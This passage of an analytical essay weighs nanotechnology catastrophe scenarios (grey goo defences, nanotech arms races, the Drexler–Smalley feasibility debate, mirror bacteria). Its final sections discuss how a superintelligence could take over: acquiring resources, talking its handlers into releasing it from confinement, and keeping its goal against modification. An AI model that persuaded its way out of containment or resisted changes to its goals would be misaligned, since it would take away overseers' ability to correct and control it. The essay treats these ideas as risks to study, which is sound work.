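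Bostrom's conclusion is hard to fault if all of his conditions hold, but a government could rarely tell whether they did. He wanted the public to debate the question in advance because he thought waiting for a demonstration of the danger might be fatal.

### Freitas's case for defence

Freitas directed his argument mainly at Joy, who wanted to give up some lines of research. He thought an attempted ban on that research would fail and would mostly slow down the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. He preferred to ban only the dangerous kinds of replicator and have lighter rules for safer machines, much as governments have different rules for fireworks, plastic explosives and nuclear weapons. He admitted that some criminals and outlaw states would ignore this narrower ban, so he also wanted monitoring and ready defences. By late 2003, Joy had moved some way towards this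 view, saying that people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start".

In his 2000 paper, Freitas argued that defenders would have three advantages while hostile replicators were still multiplying:

- **Preparation:** defenders can build and position overwhelming numbers of robots in advance, and these do not need to copy themselves.
- **Efficiency:** the replicators have to copy themselves and avoid attack at the same time, while the defending robots only have to attack.
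- **Leverage:** disabling a complex machine usually takes less material, energy and time than building one.

He expressed the balance as a simple condition. Defending robots with total mass M_d can stop a population of replicators with mass M_r from growing if

M_d ≥ (t_d/τ) · M_r

where t_d is the time a defender takes to find and disable one replicator and τ is the replication time. If a defender needs one second and a replicator needs 100 seconds to copy itself, the defenders need only 1% of the replicators' mass.

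Freitas expected t_d to be much shorter than τ in most cases. But t_d includes the search, and hostile machines would be hard to find while they were rare. Elsewhere in the paper he allows a monitoring robot 100 seconds to enter and examine one living cell, the same time his fastest plausible replicator takes to copy itself. If defenders had to search cell by cell, they would need at least as much mass as the replicators, and far more if most cells contained no replicators.

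This is why his surveillance system is so large. He estimated that the biosphere contains about 3 × 10²⁶ non-bacterial cells. Visiting each one once a year, at 100 seconds a visit, would take about 10²¹ robots. Their total volume would be about 1,000 cubic metres, less than half that of an Olympic swimming pool. They would use about 10 gigawatts, or 0.1% of the power people generated at the time. If a redwood tree contained a milligram of hostile machines, the system would first detect them in about a tenth of a second.

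The monitoring system would also work well against smaller numbers of replicators. If each replicator settles in a separate cell and a monitor always recognises them, the first encounter should come when their number reaches roughly one year divided by the replication time. For machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds, that is about 300,000 replicators, which would together weigh around half a billionth of a gram. A single machine could produce that many in about 20 minutes. Slower growth would not help replicators hide, since machines that took a day to copy themselves would be detected when there were only a few hundred.

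But nobody could build 10²¹ monitors without mature molecular manufacturing. Freitas assumed that attackers and defenders would have equally advanced technology and that the defenders had prepared. Bostrom worried about the period before defenders could prepare. Both could therefore be right, since a shield could work well once it exists and the period before it could still be dangerous.

The shield might also be dangerous. Joy replied to Freitas that any such defence looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he did not believe people would ever try to use it. Defensive robots that could not copy themselves would not multiply out of control as replicators might. But they would be inside the cells of nearly every plant and animal, including people, and a fault in how they recognised an enemy could do great harm. Whoever controlled them would also have extraordinary power over everyone else.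 Freitas listed telling friend from foe as a research topic, but did not say who should control the system.

For the nearer future, Freitas recommended infrared satellites to watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots. He also wanted robots to take regular samples from land, sea and air, as the pace of development required. Replicators on the seabed would slightly warm the water above them. He calculated that ordinary instruments could detect them once their total mass worldwide reached about 20 million kilograms, when they would have used less than a billionth of the ocean's non-living carbon. This figure assumes that they are spread evenly over the whole seabed, and the instruments would have to be in the right places.

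### Airborne replicators as a test

Of the cases Freitas worked through, "gray dust" leaves defenders the least time. It consists of airborne replicators that would build themselves from gases in the air, run on sunlight and multiply until they shaded the ground. Watching for hot spots would probably not help much, because most of the sunlight the replicators used would have warmed the Earth anyway. Freitas calculated a replication time of about 46 minutes. Starting from one machine, the dust would reach 1% of full opacity after 1.85 days and full opacity after two days. Instruments could detect a change in sunlight of about 1%, so defenders who relied on them would have about 3.5 hours to respond.

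The warning time before full opacity is

t = τ · ln(1/f)

where f is the fraction of full opacity at which somebody notices the dust. Because of the logarithm, much better detectors buy only a little more time.

| Share of full opacity at detection | Replicators per cubic metre | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 million | 3.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 7 hours |
| 0.0001% | 500 | 10.6 hours |
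| 0.000001% | 5 | 14 hours |

Freitas thought that detection near the level in the last row might be possible, because dust monitors in microchip factories already registered about ten particles per cubic metre. But the air in those factories is extremely clean, while quiet country air contains about 20 million particles per cubic metre. Even at 1% of full opacity, ordinary dust would outnumber the replicators by four to one. In the last row, a monitor would have to pick out one replicator among about four million other particles. Defenders would need instruments that could recognise individual machines, running continuously in enough places around the world to catch a local outbreak.

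The 3.5-hour figure may be too pessimistic for other reasons. Freitas left out the time the machines would need to spread, which could be weeks if they came from one place. He also defined full opacity as the point where their combined cross-section equals the area of the Earth, but many of them would overlap, so about 37% of the sunlight would still get through. From then on they would shade one another, so their population would grow linearly instead of exponentially, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Most plants and people could survive a few dark days, so missing the 3.5-hour deadline would not mean total loss.

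They would still have to clean the air. Freitas proposed doing this with non-replicating robots that carry pieces of extremely fine net. A million sites, about one per town, would each launch 88 kg of these robots above the dust. The nets would sink through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours.

This is very slow compared with the dust, whose replicators could multiply about 40-trillion-fold in 24 hours with plenty of light. If sweeps took that long, each would have to miss fewer than one machine in 40 trillion to reduce their numbers over time. Freitas estimated that about one in a billion would be inside insects, and said defenders would have to quarantine or inspect the insects that passed through the nets.

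Freitas also wrote that 10,000 times as much netting could filter the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes. The dust would grow by only about 40% between passes, so nets that caught a third of it each time would be enough to stop it from increasing. By his figures, this netting would weigh about 44 million tonnes, and defenders would have to make and install it beforehand. Freitas seems right that defenders could win if they had prepared on this scale. Without the nets, even 14 hours of warning would help little, which supports Bostrom's worry about the period before a defence is ready.

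Freitas also compared defence against replicators to firefighting, where the response grows from a kitchen extinguisher to fleets of aircraft. But fire services learned their methods from a great many fires. Bostrom regarded trial and error as useless against existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

### Arms races and first strikes

A shield that stopped every lone attacker would not prevent a war between states. Gubrud (1997) examined this danger in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, using two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead, because each side then fears that the other will. A crisis is unstable if the side that moves first, for example by mobilising, seizing territory or attacking, gains a significant advantage in the fighting that follows.

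Gubrud thought molecular manufacturing would virtually guarantee unstable arms races. He supposed assemblers could copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes and a full military build-up might take only a day. At that rate, a country that started 15 minutes late would have half its rival's forces, and one that started an hour late would be behind by 16 to one. Gubrud thought an advantage of even a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike.

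These ratios depend heavily on the replication time. If production doubled every 10,000 seconds instead, closer to the figure that Open Philanthropy reported, an hour's delay would leave the slower side behind by only about 1.3 to one, though a day's delay would still leave it behind by about 400 to one. The lead would be temporary, because both sides would eventually run short of materials and energy. The temptation to attack might therefore be greatest early on, when leaders had the least time to think.

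Gubrud expected striking first to give an advantage at sea and in space because rival forces would mix there. During the Cold War, missile submarines made a first strike less attractive because an attacker could not find them all. Swarms of tiny sensors would remove that protection. As each side added more weapons to the same waters, the distance between opposing machines and the time needed to destroy them would shrink. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, but the victim's orders to respond could travel no faster than light.

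Nuclear deterrence might not prevent war either. Gubrud described deep shelters for whole populations, large numbers of cheap interceptors, and sabotage devices the size of tiny insects that could disable missiles before a war began. He did not expect any country to get far enough ahead to use all of these safely, but he considered each country's fear that a rival might do so the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. As a warning, he noted that the nuclear arms race led to the Cuban missile crisis only 13 years after the first Soviet bomb.

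Molecular manufacturing might also weaken some of the reasons for peace. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay for the think tank IEET, Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that countries able to make everything at home would have less incentive to stay on good terms with others. Gubrud made a similar point about the decline of trade. This may be true, although heavy trade between the European powers did not prevent war in 1914.

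Treder and Phoenix wrote the chapter on nanotechnology in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, they list dangers including a fast arms race leading to global war, severe economic disruption and worldwide oppressive government. They do not name runaway replicators, though their list ends with "and more". They thought much would depend on how long it took before manufacturing systems could spread exponentially.

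The physicist Jürgen Altmann's book *Military Nanotechnology* surveys existing military programmes in the United States and elsewhere, and discusses preventive arms control, which means agreeing on limits before anyone deploys the weapons. In a review quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Treder described the book as an overview of a technology that could trigger a new arms race and gravely threaten international stability. Much of the book covers ordinary nanotechnology, such as better materials and electronics, which does not require assemblers. Kosal wrote in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that a class of nanotechnological weapons able to alter the geopolitical landscape "remains to be realized".

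Gubrud's predictions concern assemblers that do not exist, so the record of ordinary nanotechnology is not evidence for or against them. He also thought that advanced AI could create essentially the same dangers without assemblers, by automating weapons production and the planning of war. If so, the risk of an unstable arms race does not depend on molecular nanotechnology.

Gubrud proposed an international security system in which countries would open their territory to monitoring. He argued that inspectors could verify a promise not to build huge arsenals even if they could not verify a ban on assemblers. This is more practical than trying to find every small laboratory, but if a country could complete a build-up in a day, as his figures suggest, inspectors would have to notice it and governments would have to respond within hours. Gubrud accepted that a weak agreement would probably collapse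 in a serious crisis, and he wanted rules in place before any large confrontation began. The Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* also called on the existing arms control and non-proliferation regime to take up the problem. An article on Nanotechnology Now urged the United States to lead a cooperative system of regulation before the technology arrived.

### When a war would be terminal

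A war that left survivors able to rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom moved from the outbreak of war to "potentially causing global terminal destruction" in a single sentence, without explaining how the last people would die.

Gubrud expected such a war to be enormously destructive, but parts of his account suggest that many people might survive. He saw no use for a germ programmed to kill people if the enemy's war machine did not need people to run. He thought that a country with a large enough lead might disarm its rivals with few casualties if neither side used nuclear weapons. The shelters he described could protect an entire population, with life support that did not depend on outside air. Survivors who still had assemblers and the knowledge to use them could also rebuild much faster than survivors of a nuclear war today.

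A winner might then impose a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential disaster but not one of the sudden extinctions that Bostrom ranked.

To cause extinction, the weapons would probably have to keep killing after the governments that launched them had collapsed, and reach even people in shelters. Replicators able to operate outdoors might do this, but a weapon that would also consume its owner's country has little use on a battlefield. A government facing defeat might still threaten to release one, or build one to deter attack.

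Gubrud described another possibility that involves no replicators. Nanomachines are likely to be especially sensitive to radiation, so countries might prepare to fight them by making large areas highly radioactive. He feared arsenals of hundreds of thousands or even millions of nuclear warheads, perhaps with radiological weapons designed to poison the environment against nanomachines "and incidentally, life". Plutonium supplies would limit such a build-up, because assemblers only rearrange atoms and cannot turn other elements into plutonium. Bostrom put the world's plutonium at about 2,000 tons, roughly ten times the amount then in warheads. That would be enough for a much larger arsenal than existed in 2002, but probably not for millions of warheads without many new reactors. Whether people in deep shelters could outlast the contamination would depend on how long it remained dangerous and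 how well their life support worked, neither of which Gubrud estimated.

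## Whether such machines can be built

Freitas's two-hour grey goo scenario and Gubrud's one-day military build-up both depend on machines that build other machines molecule by molecule, quickly and with very few mistakes. Nobody has built such a machine, and physicists and chemists have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone could build one. Much of the argument has been about a single technical book.

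### What *Nanosystems* claims and leaves out

Drexler based *Nanosystems* on his doctoral thesis at MIT. The book's central process is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on a workpiece, so that a bond forms only there. Chemists normally mix reactive molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. Drexler used standard physics to estimate how far heat and quantum uncertainty would shift the machine's parts, what would damage them, and how much energy they would waste.

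Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists the performance Eric Drexler expected of such machines. They would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of most atoms. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a system of them would build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation added one atom, the system would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once.

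Drexler expected molecular machines to work quickly because smaller parts move shorter distances in each cycle. At the same speed, a part a million times smaller completes a million times as many cycles per second. He compared his work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik. The comparison describes his method fairly, but the people who did those studies already had working rockets.

The physicist Richard Jones, author of *Soft Machines* (2004), calls *Nanosystems* a very thorough attempt to lay out one way of realising Drexler's vision. He also thinks the project will be much harder than many of Drexler's followers believe. Jones (2005), in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, set supporters six tasks, which Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* reproduces in a magazine's summary. The first three asked for better computer models of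 the gears and shafts, to find out whether they would:

- hold their shape
- survive constant battering by heat, which would make "hard" parts behave more like rubber
- cope with friction without overheating

The fourth task was to model Drexler's proposed motor atom by atom, which he had never done. The fifth was to design a valve or pump that lets in only the right molecules. The last was to produce a convincing multi-year plan for building the first machines.

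The missing valve matters especially for grey goo, because a replicator in soil would be exposed to thousands of kinds of molecules, and any that got inside might jam it or react with its tools. A desktop factory could avoid this by running on purified chemicals in a sealed chamber.

Jones later said that supporters had not made a great deal of progress. New design software had led to some work on the first three tasks, but that work seemed to have stopped around 2008, and he knew of none on the motor or the valve. James Lewis, writing for the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to promote molecular nanotechnology, agreed that the issues remained "largely unanswered". The institute and the research organisation Battelle had published a technology roadmap in 2007, but Lewis knew of no updates to it. He wrote that nobody had published a detailed path from existing soft molecular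 machines to a general-purpose nanofactory.

### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, thought better design could not solve the problem. His objection concerned the last nanometre, where the bond forms. He said Drexler's robot picture "almost certainly will work" at scales above one nanometre, according to a 1997 mailing-list post by Forrest Bishop.

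Smalley set out his argument for a wide audience in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), a *Scientific American* article from which Finney posted long excerpts. The strength of a chemical bond depends on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby. Smalley reasoned that a robot adding one atom would therefore have to control every neighbouring atom too, with a separate arm for each. The arms would also be made of atoms, and they would not all fit in a space one nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would bond to the arm carrying it, so the arm often could not release it in the right place. He concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were impossible.

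Drexler replied to Smalley in an open letter, saying he had never proposed machines with a separate finger for each atom. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (*Chemical & Engineering News*, 2003) reprints the open letter with three later letters between the two men.

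Jones (2004) defended Drexler on this point in *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, although he doubted that the machines were practical. He pictured a reaction as a journey across a landscape whose height represents energy. The starting molecules sit in one deep valley and the products in another, with a mountain pass between them. The atoms could take countless other routes, but these climb much higher, so almost all the atoms go over the pass. This is why a chemist can heat a flask of ingredients and get a useful amount of the intended product without guiding any atoms. If Smalley were right that every atom needs guidance, ordinary chemistry would be impossible too. Fixing one of the molecules to a surface leaves fewer routes open and should make the reaction easier.

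Smalley conceded that a device like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes work in water and so cannot make anything that is unstable in it. Biology has never produced silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. He asked what liquid Drexler's machines would use instead, and how a nanobot would detect and replace a damaged tool.

Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water to work. A commenter on Jones's article pointed to two decades of research on enzymes that work without water, some of them better than they do in water. In *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, a letter from June 2004, Drexler said he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but of none willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Drexler's own design contained no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring the molecules together, and computers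 and spare parts would deal with errors and breakdowns.

Smalley made a better argument in his last letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had said that if one combination gave the wrong product, the designer should choose different conditions or a different target. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing reason to think the list of reliable combinations would be anything but "very, very short".

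Drexler did not produce such a list. He pointed to the range of materials that chemists already make by other methods and to the calculations in *Nanosystems*, which he said had withstood a decade of scrutiny. These give some reason for optimism, but they don't establish that any particular set of reactions is enough to build an assembler. Smalley erred in the other direction when he took the lack of a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him.

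Drexler therefore seems to have answered the fat fingers objection completely, and the claim about water mostly fails too. A weaker form of the sticky fingers problem remains. A tool has to hold its cargo firmly enough to carry it but loosely enough to release it, and nobody can settle by general argument how often this will work.

Jones described one relevant experiment, in which researchers had already used a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose sharp tip can move single molecules, to bring together pieces of two iodobenzene molecules and join them into biphenyl. They worked at 20 K (−253°C), presumably to keep the molecules still, and had to inject electrons from the tip because contact alone did not cause the reaction. This is far less than a factory would have to do, but Jones suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled out even this reaction.

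### What living cells prove

Supporters of molecular manufacturing often answer doubts about feasibility by pointing to biology. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) say that the technology does not exist and may not be feasible, but like Drexler, they count ribosomes as proof of principle. Bacteria show that free-living replicators are possible too.

Jones accepts that cells are an existence proof for advanced nanotechnology, but not that they support Drexler's design. In *Richard Jones Is Talking Sense* (2009), he described *Soft Machines* as essentially a refutation of attempts to justify *Nanosystems* from biology. As *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) summarises his case, three features of the very small cause trouble for scaled-down engineering:

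- Water acts on tiny objects like a thick syrup, so they cannot coast.
- Surrounding molecules jostle everything without pause.
- Surfaces cling together strongly.

Stiff gears have to resist molecular jostling and the attraction between parts, but cells exploit both. Proteins fold because of them, and molecules drift until they reach the right enzyme.

In *For FAI*, an online discussion of nanotechnology and AI, a contributor who works in biology pointed out that cells assemble nearly everything from a few dozen standard units, tolerate frequent errors, and constantly spend energy on repair. On this view, future molecular machines would be able to do remarkable things but would resemble living systems more than clockwork. Another contributor objected that nobody could have predicted a jet aircraft by studying birds, because evolution has to proceed through small steps that each leave a working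 animal. The biologist answered that jets depend on refined fuel and on factories that do not copy themselves.

That answer is a good one for grey goo. Engineers often outperform biology by leaving out things an organism must do for itself. A jet, for example, doesn't forage, heal or reproduce. A free-living replicator would have to do all three, or something close to it, so it would have to beat bacteria at what they do best.

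Bacteria also show that a fast growth rate is weak evidence that a replicator could consume the biosphere. One contributor quoted a physics professor as saying that we already have grey goo in the form of bacteria. *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes. At that rate, a single cell weighing about 10⁻¹⁵ kg would need about 100 doublings, or about a day and a half, to reach the 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg that Freitas gave for a fully converted biosphere. Bacteria have not done this in billions of years because they run out of food, poison their surroundings with waste, and get eaten.

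This is evidence against a replicator made much like existing life, since everything else alive has evolved alongside bacteria and can resist them. It is weaker evidence against a replicator that no predator could digest. Drexler's diamond-like machines would be indigestible, but no natural example shows that they can work.

### What the reviewers concluded

The US Congress asked the National Research Council to examine the question in a review of the country's nanotechnology programme. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), devotes four pages to it. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. But it did not accept them as a reliable guide, writing that the eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee said Drexler's questions fell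 outside both conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theoretical models.

The committee identified no error, but this is weak evidence for feasibility, because four pages leave little room to check a long technical book. Its uncertainty is not evidence of impossibility either. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had been more dismissive in 2004, saying that they had found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy noted that their discussion relied on very few sources and seemed to be about universal assemblers, not the factories Drexler had come to favour.

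Open Philanthropy called its own review a shallow investigation. Nick Beckstead, who prepared it and had once worked with Drexler at Oxford, relied mainly on conversations with Drexler, Jones, Chris Phoenix, the physicist Philip Moriarty and the bioengineer Adam Marblestone. He did not try to judge the technical arguments himself. Most of the five found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. They disagreed about which materials it could handle and how it could be developed. Drexler, Jones and Marblestone favoured a "soft" route that starts with DNA and proteins, while Moriarty preferred the "hard" route of moving atoms with microscope tips. Jones saw no clear way to get from soft machines to hard ones, though he could not rule it out.

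Drexler and Phoenix thought that a form of the technology powerful enough to be dangerous might arrive within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. That decade has passed, and in 2024 *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* still described the work as in its early stages, with no unified discipline behind it. Drexler can fairly say that nobody met his conditions. When Open Philanthropy investigated, the US government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology in general, but there was no focused effort to develop this technology. Jones, however, thought progress was slow mainly because the science was hard.

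The people Beckstead interviewed thought it extremely unlikely that a sudden leap would surprise anyone watching the field closely, though they disagreed about the possibility of a secret government project. If they are right, governments would probably have some warning before Bostrom's period of vulnerability began, but it would help only if they acted on it.

### The attempt to build with diamond

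The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle, began trying to put the theory into practice in the early 2000s. The group planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then build complex structures under programmed control, then run many tools in parallel, and finally make a nanofactory that could copy itself. The first three steps were due by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the computational physicist who writes as titotal reported that, as far as they could tell, all of the group's listed publications were theoretical or computational.

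One of the papers that titotal examined shows the sticky fingers problem in detail. The task was to place two bonded carbon atoms, called a dimer, on a diamond surface using a small diamond-like cage, which held the dimer with two germanium or silicon atoms at its tip. Lowering the tool was easy because the energy of the system fell by about 3 electronvolts when the dimer bonded to the surface as well as to the tip. That is a little less than the energy needed to break a typical carbon–carbon bond.

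The difficulty was in pulling the tip away while leaving the dimer behind, which meant overcoming an energy barrier of about 5 electronvolts. The machine could supply that much, but tearing the dimer back off the surface would take less energy. In the simulations, the germanium tool failed to leave the dimer four times out of five, and the silicon tool failed every time. The calculations also showed that two loaded tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tool could be ruined if it pulled hydrogen off a neighbour.

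A later paper from the group reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found this surprising but did not claim to be able to refute it. Even a fairly good success rate would not be enough. Freitas's smallest replicator had about 70 million atoms, or 35 million dimers. For an even chance of placing them all without a mistake, the error rate would have to be about one in 50 million. Drexler planned for designs that tolerate some faults, which would allow a higher error rate, but the tool would still have to be extremely reliable.

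At a debate in Nottingham in 2005, Moriarty pointed out that nobody had done even the most basic step, mechanically removing a hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. He then got funding to try it himself. According to titotal, who corresponded with him, his team gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces are so hard to image that apparently only one group had ever seen the atoms, and without an image the team couldn't tell whether it had succeeded. The team moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch that a microscope tip could flip.

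In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Moriarty said that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis and that Drexler had chosen his materials carefully and cleverly. But he rejected the idea that mechanosynthesis could be extended to large objects in any material. He hoped that by 2040 an operator would be able to tell a computer to build a nanostructure and leave the details to it.

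titotal concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead", and guessed that at the current pace molecular nanotechnology would take at least another 60 years, if it ever arrived. That figure is one physicist's guess, and titotal, who admitted to not being a specialist in the subject, left out the case where AI suddenly accelerates all research. A reader replied that two or perhaps three private companies were still pursuing the idea. But supporters' forecasts have done badly so far. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected molecular assembly to be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s.

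### What laboratories can do

Researchers have been arranging individual atoms for decades. In 1990, an IBM team spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms. In 2003, another team moved selected silicon atoms on a silicon surface using mechanical force alone. In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and his colleagues in Osaka reported in *Science* that they had written "Si" at room temperature by exchanging atoms between a microscope tip and the surface. The letters were made of about a dozen silicon atoms in a layer of tin and took about an hour and a half to write. In 2016, a group in Delft stored a kilobyte of data in the positions of thousands of missing chlorine atoms on cold copper.

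These are flat patterns. At the speed of the Osaka experiment, one tip would need about 1,000 years to place the 70 million atoms in Freitas's replicator, even if it could stack them in three dimensions. *Nanosystems* calls for devices that work several hundred million times faster. Automation and running many tips at once can help, but building those tips in bulk is much of what the technology is supposed to make possible.

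The soft route has produced more. Chemists in Britain made a molecular arm that picks up a small cargo molecule, moves it and releases it, driven by changes in conditions such as the acidity of the solution. In DNA origami, strands of DNA fold themselves into chosen shapes, and researchers have used it to make boxes, flasks and a device that targeted tumours in mice. In 2022, a German-led team described in *Nature* a rotary DNA motor powered by an alternating electric field.

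AI has made protein design much easier, and David Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work in the field. His group had already designed protein axles and rotors that fit together, but random thermal motion turned them and they did no useful work. In 2025 the group reported enzymes, designed with the help of AI, that carry out a reaction in several steps. The same year, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that an AI model had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the genomes worked. Such viruses replicate only by taking over a living cell, which supplies the ribosomes, raw materials and energy.

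This progress fits the first stage of Drexler's plan, in which engineers use proteins to build better tools, but it has not yet led to the second stage. The devices described here mostly work in water on materials that researchers or cells supply, and they don't assemble stiff carbon parts. A free-living replicator would have to assemble such parts and also feed and protect itself outdoors.

### Mirror bacteria

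One reader of titotal's survey objected that a replicator doesn't need to be made of diamond to kill everything, since highly engineered bacteria might do it. Biologists have debated a specific version of this worry since December 2024.

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. No such organism exists. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), published in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that nobody should make one. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells.

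They were worried because organisms recognise one another largely by molecular shape. Immune systems in people, animals and plants might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or respond to it properly, so an infection could be lethal. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many microscopic predators would struggle to digest it. It might then spread through the environment as an invasive species.

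Food is the most obvious limit on a mirror bacterium, because much of what ordinary bacteria eat would have the wrong handedness for it. The scientists argued that this might not be enough protection, since some nutrients have no handedness and would suit either kind. They estimated that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take large investments. They recommended that funders refuse to support making one unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe, and they did not trust engineered safeguards to contain it. They did not ask for a ban on all mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

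Discussion since then has mostly been about where to draw that line. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image versions of biological molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping such work, since a whole mirror organism remains far out of reach. The hardest cases are intermediate steps, such as a mirror ribosome, which would be valuable to drug makers but would also remove one obstacle to a mirror cell.

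If the warning is right, the danger depends on ordinary biochemistry and requires neither mechanosynthesis nor a solution to the sticky fingers problem. That does not make the first entry on Bostrom's list more likely, because a mirror bacterium would belong under his fifth, a genetically engineered biological agent.

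## How an unfriendly superintelligence would differ

A diamond replicator or a mirror bacterium would destroy the biosphere by eating and multiplying, without understanding what it was doing. The argument that superintelligence is dangerous has more steps. Somebody builds a system far more capable than people and gives it a goal that leaves out human welfare. Energy, materials and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so the system acquires them, and people lose their lives or their future as a side effect.

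In 2002, Bostrom gave the example of a machine that turned the solar system into a giant calculating device. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Both machines do what their makers built them to do, but the paperclip maker's goal is arbitrary, whereas the first machine began with a sensible request. Bostrom used the paperclip example to argue that a great intellect need not share human motives.

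### Whether it would be powerful enough

A superintelligence would do research better than any human and possibly better than all humans together. It could also easily copy itself onto any available hardware. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess well. It also excludes companies and the scientific community, which achieve things no individual could, but do not think as a unit and are worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

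It could research how to build better machines. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement makes the next one easier. Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) described two opposing effects in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Better AI speeds up AI research, but researchers make the easiest improvements first, so returns diminish. They expected the first effect to be stronger, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck. By the time anyone wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it.

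That part of their case is much weaker now, because developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it on computing power, to produce a leading system. If hardware stays scarce, the jump to superintelligence would probably be slower but could still happen.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any single project could outgrow the rest of the world. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use its own tools to make better tools, then suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains or human brains. He thought self-improving AI might qualify, but this is the point in dispute. If Hanson is right, many systems would improve together, and a badly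 designed one would face rivals of similar ability. People would also have more time to notice its faults.

A superintelligence, too, might be dangerous only if people let it out. Bostrom replied that one confined to an isolated computer, with only a text screen, might persuade its handlers to release it. He cited an informal experiment in which Yudkowsky played the machine. The experiment is some evidence that people can be persuaded, but we can infer little from it about a laboratory that has several layers of security and does not rely on one person's resolve.

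### Whether its goals would leave people out

People often object that a superintelligence would understand that its makers did not want to become paperclips, and Bostrom largely agreed. He thought it could surpass people at moral reasoning and even help them work out what they had meant by a request, but that it would use this ability only if its goals gave it a reason to.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), a sceptic, went through a list of claims that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found some of the other wording too full of jargon to judge. If both sides accept this, they disagree mostly about how likely a bad goal is and how much harm it could do.

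Bostrom pictured programmers giving a superintelligence a top goal, which it would then have a reason to keep. A system whose goal is to make paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if its goal changed. Yudkowsky and colleagues made the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. This tendency to preserve goals is helpful if the original goal is friendly, but very dangerous otherwise. Bostrom limited the argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal and doubted that it applied to humans, who have competing drives.

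It may not apply well to present AI systems either. Developers train a network by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it, and they cannot fully predict how it will then behave. They are therefore unlikely to promote a subgoal through a coding error, but they also cannot write in the right goal directly.

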